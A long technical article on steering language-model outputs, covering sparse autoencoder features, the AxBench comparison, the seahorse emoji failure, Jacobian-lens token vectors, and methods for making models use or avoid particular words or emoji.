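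By combining several methods, Presa and Oliveira covered all 27 emotions in Llama and 23 in Gemma. In Llama, 24 emotions had a single feature that passed. The best candidate for disgust won only 6 of 10 judgments, though a later test found another route through a feature otherwise tied to phrases such as "As a language model". Joy and adoration needed combinations:

- *Joy* came from an excitement feature and one for a reverent, grateful voice. All 15 judgments were for joy.
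- *Adoration* came from a romance feature, the same reverent voice, and a feature that makes prose show feelings through physical detail. It won 12 of 15 judgments.

Gemma had a single feature for joy, and the Llama-style combinations mostly made its text fall apart. Adoration failed in Gemma by every route.

The tokens a feature promotes did not reliably predict the emotion it produced. The embarrassment feature promotes "embarrassment" and "shame", as its label suggests. The awe feature promotes "atmospheric", "feeling" and "impact", and the horror feature promotes word endings such as "-lessly", but both produced the intended emotion. A feature with "comedy" as its top token mostly produced embarrassment. The odd tokens promoted by the Llama emoji feature are therefore weak evidence that it can't produce emoji.

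The coverage figures deserve some caution because most features had only two to seven test scenes and no human readers checked the judges. Presa and Oliveira calculate that judges choosing at random would almost never confirm an emotion, but the researchers tried many features and strengths and kept the best, and judges don't label incoherent text at random. For example, one randomly chosen feature made Llama incoherent, and the judges classified six of its seven outputs as confusion.

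The judges also rated the emotion of a scene, whether or not the scene named it. In the scenes for 15 of the emotions, Llama used emotion words almost twice as often as Gemma. For six emotions, including fear and joy, Gemma never used the word. "Naming-gate" therefore describes Llama better than Gemma.

The same method would suit emoji. Presa and Oliveira say the first scan takes seconds on an ordinary processor. However, the method would miss emoji that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Presa and Oliveira had the same problem with emotion words in French and Spanish.

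### AxBench and the replies to it

Even a feature that causes emoji might be a worse tool than a prompt or a difference of means. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods on 500 concepts per layer, taken from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2 features. Each method had to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

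score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score counts as 0, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept earns nothing.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Average over two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained on examples | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
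| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting worked best by a wide margin. Sparse autoencoder features did worse on average than difference of means, which subtracts one average activation from another. However, difference of means beat the autoencoder on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labelled text. This greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157.

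The AxBench paper acknowledges that poor labels explain part of the autoencoders' low score. Neuronpedia's labels describe what activates a feature, but the benchmark tests whether the feature produces it in the model's output. To address this, Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark on Gemma-2-9B with only the features that had an output score of at least 0.1. The steering score rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, where it was higher than that of every other steering method in the original comparison.

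Filtering accounts for only part of the reported two- to threefold improvement. The paper's rerun without a filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, well above the original figures, perhaps because the instructions differed or the judge was unstable. Filtering then multiplied those scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, and a user who wanted one of those concepts would have no feature to steer with.

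Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched features to the topic tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. With these labels, features scored close to LoRA in several subject areas, though still below prompting. However, the LoRA score comes from Wu's original concepts, and the new concepts may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Also selecting features by Arad's output score helped only modestly, so good labels may matter as much as testing the output.

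Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that prompting is a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train chatbots to follow prompts. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and see its main value in research, where it can test whether a feature's label is right. This is a reasonable defense of autoencoders as research tools, but it gives someone who just wants fewer emoji little reason to use one.

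Prompting is no longer clearly ahead of every kind of steering. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their trained system, which varies the steering strength at each token and doesn't use a sparse autoencoder, compares favorably with prompting on AxBench. The prompting result has held up: *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) obtained 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B with its own prompts, which averaged 93 tokens.

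Small differences on the benchmark mean little, partly because the judging is noisy. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), the original check found a correlation of 0.58 between the AI judge and five human raters, about the same as the 0.57 among the raters. The comparison also depends on the minimum quality required, which *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested by setting minimum ratings for fluency and instruction-following on 50 concepts. A minimum of 1.0 made little difference, but above 1.2 the scores dropped quickly, most for the methods that steered hardest. By 1.7, no concept passed for every method.

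Newer methods combine autoencoders with examples of the desired behavior. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered answers toward six levels of thinking used in education. Its method scored 0.950 on the "understand" level, compared with 0.752 for a difference-of-means method. A similar optimization without sparse features scored 0.907, so most of the gain probably came from the optimization.

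*Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders* (Gerlach, 2026) starts with contrasting texts, as the difference-of-means method does, but builds the vector from a few features whose promoted tokens fit the target. This method did better than comparable training-free methods on emotions and on AxBench. The Yelp vector picked up food from its examples, and in a small case study, a vector built with Gerlach's method picked up less unrelated subject matter of this kind. For emoji, the same selection could keep a feature that promotes 🙂 and discard one that promotes exclamation marks, if the autoencoder had learned them separately.

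## The missing seahorse emoji and the all-capitals vector

The experiments so far start with example texts or a model's activations and end with tokens, but researchers can also start from the tokens. In a failure that became a running joke in 2025, a model's activations point toward an emoji that doesn't exist. A method from 2026 turns a few words into a steering vector without any example texts.

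### Asking for a seahorse

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has no seahorse emoji. In 2025 many chatbots said that it did, then produced fish, horse and dolphin emoji when they tried to show it. The AI researcher Theia Vogel analyzed the failure that year in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, a post on her blog, vgel.me. The post opens with replies from GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

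Vogel then used the logit lens, which requires access to a model's activations. The companies behind those three chatbots don't provide that access. Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, lists Llama 3 among the models she examined. Anyone can download Llama 3, so the internal readings presumably come from it.

The explanation has four steps:

1. The model begins with something like "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji:", after which an emoji is by far the likeliest continuation.
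2. Before the final layer, the activation comes to combine "seahorse" with "emoji".
3. The unembedding scores every token against this activation. No token stands for a seahorse emoji, so a related one, such as a tropical fish, scores highest.
4. The fish becomes part of the text that the model continues. A fish after the promise of a seahorse looks like a slip, so the model writes a correction and tries again, with the same result.

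On the second step, Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang as saying that the activation for a seahorse emoji is in practice "seahorse" plus "emoji", though in principle it could be any pattern of numbers. This resembles older word vectors, where adding the vectors for two words roughly combines their meanings.

Another toy model shows how the third step goes wrong. Suppose the final activation has three numbers, for sea life, horses and emoji, and the model reaches (3,2,3). The vocabulary has four tokens, and we again skip the rescaling:

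| Token | Unembedding row | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 🐠 | (2,0,2) | 12 | 78.5% |
| 🐴 | (0,2,2) | 10 | 10.6% |
| seahorse (the word) | (2,2,0) | 10 | 10.6% |
| 🌲 | (0,0,2) | 6 | 0.2% |

A token with the row (2,2,2) would score 16 and get 98% of the probability. Without that token, the fish is by far the most likely choice, and the output doesn't show that it is a poor match. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a fish that is merely the least bad option can get the same probability as one that fits perfectly.

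Models can't produce a seahorse emoji because no sequence of bytes stands for one, so training can't teach it. Spicker's explanation, that the emoji has no token, isn't quite right. Models can spell an emoji that has no token of its own with single-byte tokens. Some models give a character number for the seahorse anyway. Artificial Analysis' *Seahorse*, a page of replies to the prompt "Show me a seahorse emoji", includes three such numbers, which belong to the deer, dodo and beaver emoji. One reply also spells out the beaver's four bytes.

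### What the readings prove

The logit lens readings fit this explanation well, but some of them could reflect the words "seahorse" and "emoji" in the question rather than preparation for the answer. The lens also only reads activations, so it can't show that later layers use "horse" when they select an emoji.

Emoji that do exist support the explanation. According to a Hacker News commenter's summary of Vogel's argument, combining "horse" with a signal for emoji in the middle layers does lead to 🐴. The model would then be handling the seahorse in its normal way, which fails only because there is no seahorse emoji for the last step to output. A researcher could test this directly by replacing "horse" with "cat" in the activation just before the emoji and checking whether the model outputs a cat emoji.

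The lens reveals less about the fourth step, the repeated corrections. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes a hypothesis by a person named van der Meulen, who notes that a statement followed by a correction is very common in training data. After a wrong emoji, a correction may be the most likely text. This is compatible with Vogel's account and doesn't require a special mechanism for noticing errors. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* connects the behavior to sycophancy, and describes ChatGPT as bending the truth to give a satisfying answer. Sycophancy might explain the initial "yes", but it doesn't explain why the model then outputs a fish emoji.

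The "yes" is a separate mistake. Vogel offers two possible reasons for it in a passage quoted on the blog duncan.dev. Models may have learned it from training data written by the many people who wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, or people and models may both generalize from the many other sea animals that do have emoji. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

The model's knowledge of the world seems to be wrong here, and more factual training would probably help, though Spicker argues the opposite on both points. Whether Unicode contains a seahorse is a fact about the world, and a model that answers "no" never reaches the step that fails.

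Some models correctly answered "no". Artificial Analysis shows eight replies on a page with a November 2025 timestamp in its title. Three correctly state that the emoji doesn't exist, and the other five treat it as real. In one of those five, which runs on for pages, the model says partway through that the seahorse emoji doesn't exist, offers a crab, and goes back to searching. A Hacker News user reported that GPT-5 with extended reasoning got the answer right after nearly two minutes. Another user reported that ChatGPT gave a sensible explanation of the phenomenon, followed by a "fun fact" claiming that Unicode does have a seahorse, and then the usual string of wrong emoji.

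In March 2026 Spicker still wrote that models almost never admit the emoji is missing, which is too strong given those three replies. Newer models have since replaced all of these models, so this evidence doesn't show whether the best models of late 2026 still fail.

### What the seahorse means for steering

If Vogel's account is right, an activation can represent something specific that the model has no way to write. A steering vector might likewise represent exactly the intended style or symbol and still produce something else, because the output depends on which tokens lie nearby. Increasing the steering strength wouldn't help. In the toy model, doubling the activation to (6,4,6) only raises the probability of the fish from 79% to 96%.

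If models write emoji by combining a topic with a general "emoji" component, as this account suggests, an emoji vector would only need to supply that component. The topic would come from the text, so the same vector would produce 🐴 in a sentence about horses and 🍕 in one about pizza.

Adding vectors may not work this neatly, though. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained pairs of vectors that each steer toward their own task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they aren't evidence that ordinary style vectors do. But they show that the later layers need not process the sum of "seahorse" and "emoji" as "seahorse emoji", even if each part works alone.

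### Turning a word into a vector

The simplest way to steer a model toward a token is to add the token's row of the unembedding matrix to the activations. This should work near the output, but if the vector is added at an earlier layer, later layers can transform it and produce a quite different effect.

The Jacobian lens, introduced earlier as a way to read activations, estimates what the later layers do to a push. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* writes this estimate as

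Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,ₜ

Here hₗ,ₜ is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The average is over positions and prompts. Each entry of the matrix Jₗ gives how much one number in the final activation typically changes when one number at layer ℓ changes slightly. Results from a single prompt would mix a direction's general effect with effects specific to that text, and averaging keeps mostly the general effect.

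To read an activation h, multiply it by Jₗ and then apply the rescaling and the unembedding as usual. To go from a token to a vector, run the calculation the other way:

v_token = w_token · Jₗ

where w_token is the token's row in the unembedding. The result is the direction at layer ℓ that, on average, most raises the token's score now or later.

Take the first toy model, in which the emoji has the row (2,0) and the full stop has (0,1). Suppose that between an early layer and the output, the model swaps the two numbers and triples one of them:

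| | Early first number | Early second number |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on final first number | 0 | 3 |
| Effect on final second number | 1 | 0 |

The emoji's vector at the early layer is then (0,6) and the full stop's is (1,0). Steering there with the emoji's unembedding row, (2,0), would raise the full stop's score instead. The same error occurs when reading with the logit lens, which gives the early activation (4,0) a score of 8 for the emoji and 0 for the full stop. The correct scores are 0 and 4.

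Anthropic's researchers tested these token vectors mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. The researchers measured how far the activation lay along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation alone. The model then answered "Rugby". Swapping "horse" and "cat" in the same way would provide the missing test of Vogel's account.

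They also compared token vectors with a more familiar kind of steering vector. For each concept, they took the activation just before Claude's answer to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a part that up to 16 token vectors could build and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When the researchers used each kind of vector at the same size in exchanges like the one for sports, the new word reached the model's five likeliest outputs at very different rates:

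| Vector used for the exchange | New word in the top five |
|---|---|
| Token vectors | 88% |
| Part that token vectors can build | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

A small, readable part of a vector can therefore produce most of the vector's effect on word choice. This may help explain why the steering vectors that Nadaf found so effective read as nonsense, although he tested tasks rather than naming a concept.

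### Naming a style and writing in it

Style may depend on the remainder much more than naming does. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude the same passage with one of two questions in front of it. One asked only for the next word, which had to fit the passage's tense, dialect, register or grammar, and the other asked Claude to name that property. "Past" appeared in the lens while Claude read the passage only when it had to name the tense, but Claude still used the past tense when it just had to continue the text.

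Claude evidently used the tense without activating the tense's name. Adding the vector for "past" strengthens that name, but may or may not change the tense of the writing. The same is true of "formal", "lowercase" and "emoji". Stolfo's lowercase vector promoted the word "lower" and produced lowercase text, but it came from real requests and could have contained much more than the name.

In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) ran a small experiment to test whether a few tokens are enough to change a model's style. He used Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on his MacBook. Neuronpedia had already published a Jacobian lens for the model, so he could pick a couple of tokens related to a behavior and work backwards to a vector.

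Makwana's baseline was an existing vector that makes the model answer entirely in capitals. Its makers had retrained a model to write in capitals and derived the vector from the result. Makwana's method needs no retraining or example texts.

Makwana reports that vectors built from tokens worked very well for simple behaviors, such as answering in all capitals or speaking in a strange manner. For complex behaviors that a few words can't clearly represent, they were brittle and prone to producing hallucinations. This is one person's informal experiment on one small model, and capitals are close to the easiest target. Capitals were also among the requests that steered best in Stolfo's experiments, where the capitals vector made pieces of text such as "TH" and "AND" more likely. Makwana's method works in the opposite direction, starting with pieces of text and building a vector from them.

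All-capitals text suits the method for two reasons. The vocabulary contains many all-capitals tokens, so the style is visible in individual tokens, unlike a style such as dry humor. Capitals also belong everywhere in the answer, so the steering can stay constant throughout. Emoji are also visible in individual tokens, at least where the tokenizer keeps them whole, but they belong only in some places.

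The lens adds some error. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy estimates to the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, estimates a separate matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so the same reverse calculation would work, but they tested it for reading activations, not for steering.

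*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes another problem. A lens can score well just by favoring common tokens such as commas and spaces. In one comparison the Jacobian lens scored higher at 7 of 11 layers, but its top readings across all the prompts were only nine different tokens, all generic filler. If token vectors share such a component, a vector built from one or two of them will contain it too. Subtracting the average of many unrelated token vectors should remove most of it, much as "Love" worked only after Turner and colleagues subtracted "Hate".

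### Building a vector from "emoji" or from 🙂

The obvious word to build an emoji vector from is "emoji", which many tokenizers treat as one or two tokens. The experiment on tense suggests that this vector would mostly make the model mention emoji rather than use them. Vogel's readings are more encouraging, because an "emoji" component seems to be present just before the model writes one. But her prompt asked about an emoji by name, which could explain that component. A better check would apply the lens just before an emoji that a model adds unprompted, say in a birthday message. If "emoji" still ranks highly there, the word's vector has a reasonable chance of producing the symbols. If not, the model probably represents the word separately from the habit of using emoji.

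Starting from emoji tokens avoids this problem but creates another. Each emoji also has a meaning, so the vector for 🐠 promotes fish as well as emoji. Averaging over many different emoji should reduce this. In the seahorse toy model, the average of the rows for 🐠, 🐴 and 🌲 is about (0.7, 0.7, 2), which is mostly the emoji component. With hundreds of varied emoji, the topic components should shrink further. But faces and hearts are so common that the average could easily end up cheerful, and the vector would then make the text warmer as well as adding emoji.

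If the tokenizer splits an emoji, the Jacobian lens could supply a vector only for a fragment of it, although the lens's creators describe extensions for longer words and phrases. A fragment's vector might still be useful. A fragment that begins hundreds of emoji has no particular topic, so its vector might roughly mean "an emoji comes next", and the rest of the model would determine which one. The seahorse case suggests that the model would produce a sensible emoji when a suitable one exists. Nobody seems to have tried steering with such a vector, and the model might fail to complete the fragment.

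Timing is still harder to control. The average in Jₗ includes every later position, so a token's vector promotes the token at some point rather than immediately. In another Anthropic experiment, for example, researchers added the vector for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's message, told Claude that a thought might have been planted in its activations, and asked it to report anything it detected. Claude reported the planted word in most trials, but the vector didn't make the word appear before a point in the answer where it fit.

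A constant vector produced that behavior, which is close to what token gating requires. Unlike in most of the style experiments, the researchers added the vector only to the user's message, so Claude could draw on it through attention when it was relevant to the answer. For emoji, the risk is that the planted "emoji" would never be relevant to an ordinary answer and so would never appear.

Telling a model "Don't use emojis" could strengthen its internal "emoji" component even as it reduces the number of emoji. When the researchers told Claude to ignore a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when they didn't mention it, though less often than when they told Claude to concentrate on it. If the emoji instruction has a similar effect, a vector made by comparing prompts with and without it would partly push toward emoji. Subtracting a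 vector made from emoji tokens avoids this because no prompt mentions emoji.

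## Making a model include or avoid one word

A vector made from "Don't use emojis" might push partly toward emoji, because the request mentions them. Stolfo and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to make models use or avoid a given word, which is close to the simplest test of token gating. None of their words was an emoji, but the same reasoning should mostly apply to emoji.

### One vector for each word

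The tests used 203 prompts from IFEval, 86 that require a particular word and 117 that forbid one. Every word needs its own vector. To make one, the researchers took 20 questions, often unrelated to the word, and added a request to include it. The rest of the method was the same as for lowercase and bullet lists. Because 20 questions are enough, someone could build a vector whenever a new word came up.

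The calibrated strength that worked for formats was sometimes too weak here, especially for Gemma 2 2B. Stolfo and colleagues point out that a request for a word has a very different effect on a question where the word fits and on one where it doesn't, so the average may suit neither. They therefore tried four strengths at two or three late layers. Their test set had 276 questions, each with a word that GPT-4o expected to appear in the answer. They kept the most accurate setting at which no output became suspiciously predictable:

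| Model | Strength to include a word | Strength to avoid a word |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 40 | −100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | −120 |

Avoiding a word took stronger steering than including one in both models, though the comparison is rough because the layers differ slightly. The result makes sense because a word to be included has to appear only once in an answer, while a word to be avoided has to be prevented at every token. For example, a word with a probability of 0.01% at each of 200 positions would appear in about 2% of answers. Raising its logit by 5 relative to all other tokens would make it appear in about 95% of them.

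### The vector that promoted the forbidden word

To make a model avoid a word, the researchers first did the obvious thing. They added requests such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer" and took the difference as before. Then they applied the unembedding to the resulting vectors from layer 30 of Phi-3:

| Forbidden word | Some of the tokens the vector promotes |
|---|---|
| books | books, Books, book |
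| fish | fish, Fish, marine |
| Europe | Europe, European |
| urbanization | urban, Urban, rural |
| adult | youth, Child, Children |
| hypothesis | instead, Instead |

For most of these words, adding the vector would make the forbidden word *more* likely. The exceptions are "adult" and "hypothesis", whose vectors promote possible substitutes or the word "instead".

The researchers instead made a vector for *including* the word and subtracted it. On Phi-3's test questions, this kept the word out more often than adding the "do not use" vector did, and it damaged the text less.

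A toy model shows why the sign matters. Suppose one number in the activation records how relevant "fish" is, and another records whether the prompt requires the word (positive) or forbids it (negative). Both requests make "fish" relevant, so they differ only in the second number:

| Steering | Change in "fish" | Change in "required" |
|---|---|---|
| Add the "include fish" vector | +3 | +2 |
| Add the "do not use fish" vector | +3 | −2 |
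| Subtract the "include fish" vector | −3 | −2 |

Near the output, the word's logit depends mostly on the first number, so adding the "do not use" vector raises the logit. Subtracting the "include" vector lowers it and still leaves the second number on the "forbidden" side.

Other experiments support the idea that a prohibition leaves the word in the activations. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's activations. Recovery was best when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, somewhat worse when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and far worse when the concept was absent. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) makes the same point about instructions not to mention something. It also notes an opposing effect, in which some attention heads lower the probability of repeating certain words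 already in the text.

### Why the written instruction still works

If "do not use fish" makes "fish" more prominent inside the model, it may seem odd that models ever obey it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied this in Qwen2.5-7B with 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer. One prompt, for example, asks for the capital of France and forbids "Paris". He sampled 16 answers to each and compared the results with the word's probability when nothing forbade it:

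| Probability of the word without the instruction | Answers that used it anyway |
|---|---|
| under 20% | 5% |
| 20–40% | 14% |
| 40–60% | 21% |
| 60–80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

The instruction usually lowered the word's probability, but raised it for about one prompt in six. This happened on 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the rule and 13% of those where it didn't. Most failures therefore occurred because the instruction had too little effect, rather than because it backfired.

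Rana also looked for where the instruction takes effect. He ran the prompt with the instruction, but replaced the activation at one layer with the activation from a run without it. Both activations came from the position just before the answer. When the model had obeyed the instruction, replacing the last layer's activation raised the forbidden word's probability by 38 percentage points. Replacements in the first 18 of the 28 layers did almost nothing, so the suppression at that position was present only in the later layers.

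This suggests another reason why the "do not use" vectors failed. Stolfo and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began a long answer. The first token of such an answer is rarely the forbidden word, so there was probably little to suppress yet. The activation would represent the word as part of the prompt's topic, but contain little of the suppression. Rana's prompts, by contrast, end at the point where the model either produces the word or avoids it. A vector recorded partway through an answer, just before the forbidden word, might therefore work when added rather than subtracted. That would fit the earlier finding that activations from just before a behaviour make the best steering vectors, but neither study tested it.

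The choice of layers also leaves some doubt, because the search on Phi-3 covered only layers 24, 26 and 28 out of 32. Adding the vector at an earlier layer would leave more layers to turn "fish, forbidden" into avoiding the word.

For emoji, the safer recipe is to build a vector from "use emojis" and subtract it.

### Results with and without a written instruction

Subtracting the "include" vector significantly reduced both models' use of forbidden words when the prompt contained no written instruction. When the prompt already forbade the word, subtracting the vector reduced its use further, but this reduction was significant only for Gemma. Adding the vector made both models use requested words more often, with or without a written request, but the charts don't mark those increases as statistically significant.

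In one example, the model had to give the steps for documenting something in SAP, a business software package, without using the word "step". With the instruction alone, it still ended its guide with "By following these steps". With steering, the ending became "By following this comprehensive guide". The new wording is just as natural, and the vector didn't need to specify it.

At the chosen settings, the average quality score fell by at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Phi-3, the researchers also tried strengths up to −150 for avoiding words. Accuracy kept improving as the steering grew stronger, while quality gradually declined.

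However, even the better steering settings kept the words out of only about 60% to 70% of answers to the 276 test questions, where the words were likely to appear. A user who forbids a word would notice that failure rate.

### How much a lower probability leaves

These leaks are what the formula for probabilities predicts. Suppose steering lowers an emoji's logit by s relative to all other tokens. Then

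new odds = old odds × e^(−s)

where the odds are p/(1 − p). A shift of 3 divides the odds by about 20. At a spot where an emoji had a probability of 60%, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.075, which leaves a probability of 7%.

Over a whole answer, small probabilities add up. If an emoji has a probability p at each of n positions, the chance that the answer contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and 200 tokens, 87% of answers contain an emoji before steering. The table shows what remains as the shift grows:

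| Shift in the logit | Probability where it was 60% | Probability where it was 1% | Answers of 200 tokens with an emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 87% |
| 1 | 36% | 0.37% | 52% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.05% | 10% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.007% | 1.4% |
| 7.6 | 0.08% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |

A shift of 3 removes about 95% of the emoji, which is a large effect by most standards, but one answer in ten still contains one. Reducing that to less than one in a thousand requires a shift of about 7.6, and a service that writes a million answers a day would still produce about a thousand with emoji.

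The calculation assumes that every position has the same probability, that positions are independent and that the shift is constant, none of which holds in real text. Emoji cluster at the ends of sentences and list items, and one emoji often leads to another. Suppose the same average of two emoji per answer came from four places with a 50% chance each. A shift of 3 would then leave an emoji in 18% of answers instead of 10%, and reaching 0.1% would take a shift of 8.3. In this sense, steering is least effective where an emoji was already most likely. Rana's results for written instructions follow the same pattern, with the most violations where the word was most likely to begin with.

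A stronger push reduces the leaks but has side effects. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar rows in the unembedding, so a vector that greatly lowers the logit of "fish" will usually lower that of "marine" too. The push also applies at the many positions where no emoji was likely, and can change which ordinary words the model chooses there.

### Blocking tokens at the output

A program can guarantee that a token never appears by setting its logit to minus infinity before the softmax. The token's probability is then exactly zero, regardless of the activations.

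Deciding which tokens to block is difficult. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic". Blocking the first token also bans every other word that starts with it. The researchers tried to stop Gemma-3-12B from using overworked phrases that make text sound machine-written by giving the first token of each phrase a logit penalty of 100, effectively banning it. With 8,000 phrases on the list, writing quality fell to 28 out of 100, and the text was full of repetition and spelling errors.

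Emoji have the same problem at the byte level. UTF-8 stores ❤ as E2 9D A4 and the em dash as E2 80 94. If a tokenizer splits these characters into bytes, blocking the first byte of ❤ also removes the em dash, curly quotation marks and the euro sign. Many tokenizers have whole tokens for such common punctuation, so fewer characters are lost, but rarer symbols that start with E2 would still disappear. Blocking the first byte of 1️⃣ is worse, because that byte is the ordinary digit 1.

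Paech and colleagues avoid this by waiting. Their sampler lets the model write until a complete forbidden phrase has appeared, then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability, before rescaling, is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is a setting from 0 to 1. Expressed as a change in the logit, this is a shift of 23 times s, so s = 0.13 corresponds to the shift of 3 in the table above. Unlike a steering vector, it applies only where the forbidden phrase was about to appear. At settings below 1, a phrase can still get through if it is much likelier than the alternatives. This allows the word "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries, for example. The sampler suppressed all 8,000 phrases without lowering writing quality, but the repeated backtracking cut the speed of generation by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list.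 A ban on emoji would presumably trigger far less often. It could also check finished characters, so that ❤ and the em dash no longer get in each other's way.

Banning tokens doesn't remove a model's tendency to express what those tokens mean. Paech and colleagues cite earlier work in which models produced slightly altered spellings or related forms of banned words. A model that can't write 🙂 may write ":)" or "*smiles*" instead.

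### Three ways to play Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using several forbidden ones. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, used 194 Italian cards from the game to compare a written instruction, blocking and steering directly. A description counted as valid if it contained neither the target word nor any forbidden word or related form. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model:

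| Method | Valid descriptions |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% |
| Steering with sparse autoencoder features | 55.7% |
| Written instruction | 91.2% |
| Blocking after each finished word, with backtracking | 96.4% |
| Blocking a fixed list of tokens | 98.5% |

To steer the model, the researchers gave it a sentence stating that a word was forbidden and picked the feature most active on that word. They did this for every forbidden word on a card and steered away from the average of the features' directions. Steering can do better than this. Earlier experiments found that features that detect a word are often poor at producing or preventing it, and averaging several directions weakens the push against each. The steered model also had no written instruction.

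Even 55.7% may overstate the method's success. In the sample that human players tried to guess from, 45% of the steered descriptions had switched language, most often to English, French or Spanish. Descriptions written under the instruction stayed in Italian, and 6% of the blocked ones switched. A description in English easily avoids a list of Italian words, so some of the apparent success probably came from switching language.

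The fixed list can block many more tokens than a card requires. One card forbids "per la miseria", an exclamation of surprise. Because the phrase contains "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"), the program blocked all 2,171 tokens that share a beginning with either word. On average, it blocked 469 of the model's 262,145 tokens per card.

Blocking some words can also make a model use other unwanted words more often. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b played without reasoning first, it gave away the target word in 12.9% of unrestricted descriptions. Blocking the forbidden words raised this to 17.5%, whereas the written instruction lowered it to 3.1%. The program had blocked the other obvious words but not the target word, so the model used that word more often. Similarly, a model blocked from using 🙂 might write ":)" instead.

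Human players still guessed the word most often from descriptions written under blocking (38%), followed by steered descriptions (31%) and those written under the instruction (23%). The researchers suggest that the instruction made the model too cautious, while blocking forced it to find a more precise paraphrase.

### Training a vector to suppress

The vectors so far come from averages or from a sparse autoencoder, and nothing in either method checks that subtracting the vector works. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors for both directions at once with a method called RePS. For each concept, the training data are 72 questions, each with one answer that contains the concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts a vector w to meet two goals:

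1. When the program adds w to the activations, the answer with the concept should become likelier than the plain one.
2. When the program removes w from the activations, the plain answer should become likelier than the one with the concept.

The removal step is

h' = h − (max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²)·w

If w is (2,0) and the activation h is (3,1), then h·w is 6 and ‖w‖² is 4, so the step subtracts 1.5·w and leaves (0,1). An activation with no component in the direction of w stays the same. The comparison between the two answers uses the average log-probability per token, so that a short answer has no built-in advantage.

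To test suppression, the researchers used questions that ask for the concept and tried to keep it out of the answer. They simply subtracted the trained vector, without using the removal step. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines absence of the concept, following the rest of the question and fluency, as in AxBench. They compared RePS with a vector trained only to predict answers that contain the concept, and with a written instruction to avoid it:

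| Model and layer | Written instruction | RePS | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.205 | 1.211 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.100 | 1.154 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.834 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.940 |

The written instruction worked best in every case. RePS, which trains for both directions, improved on ordinary training only in the two larger models.

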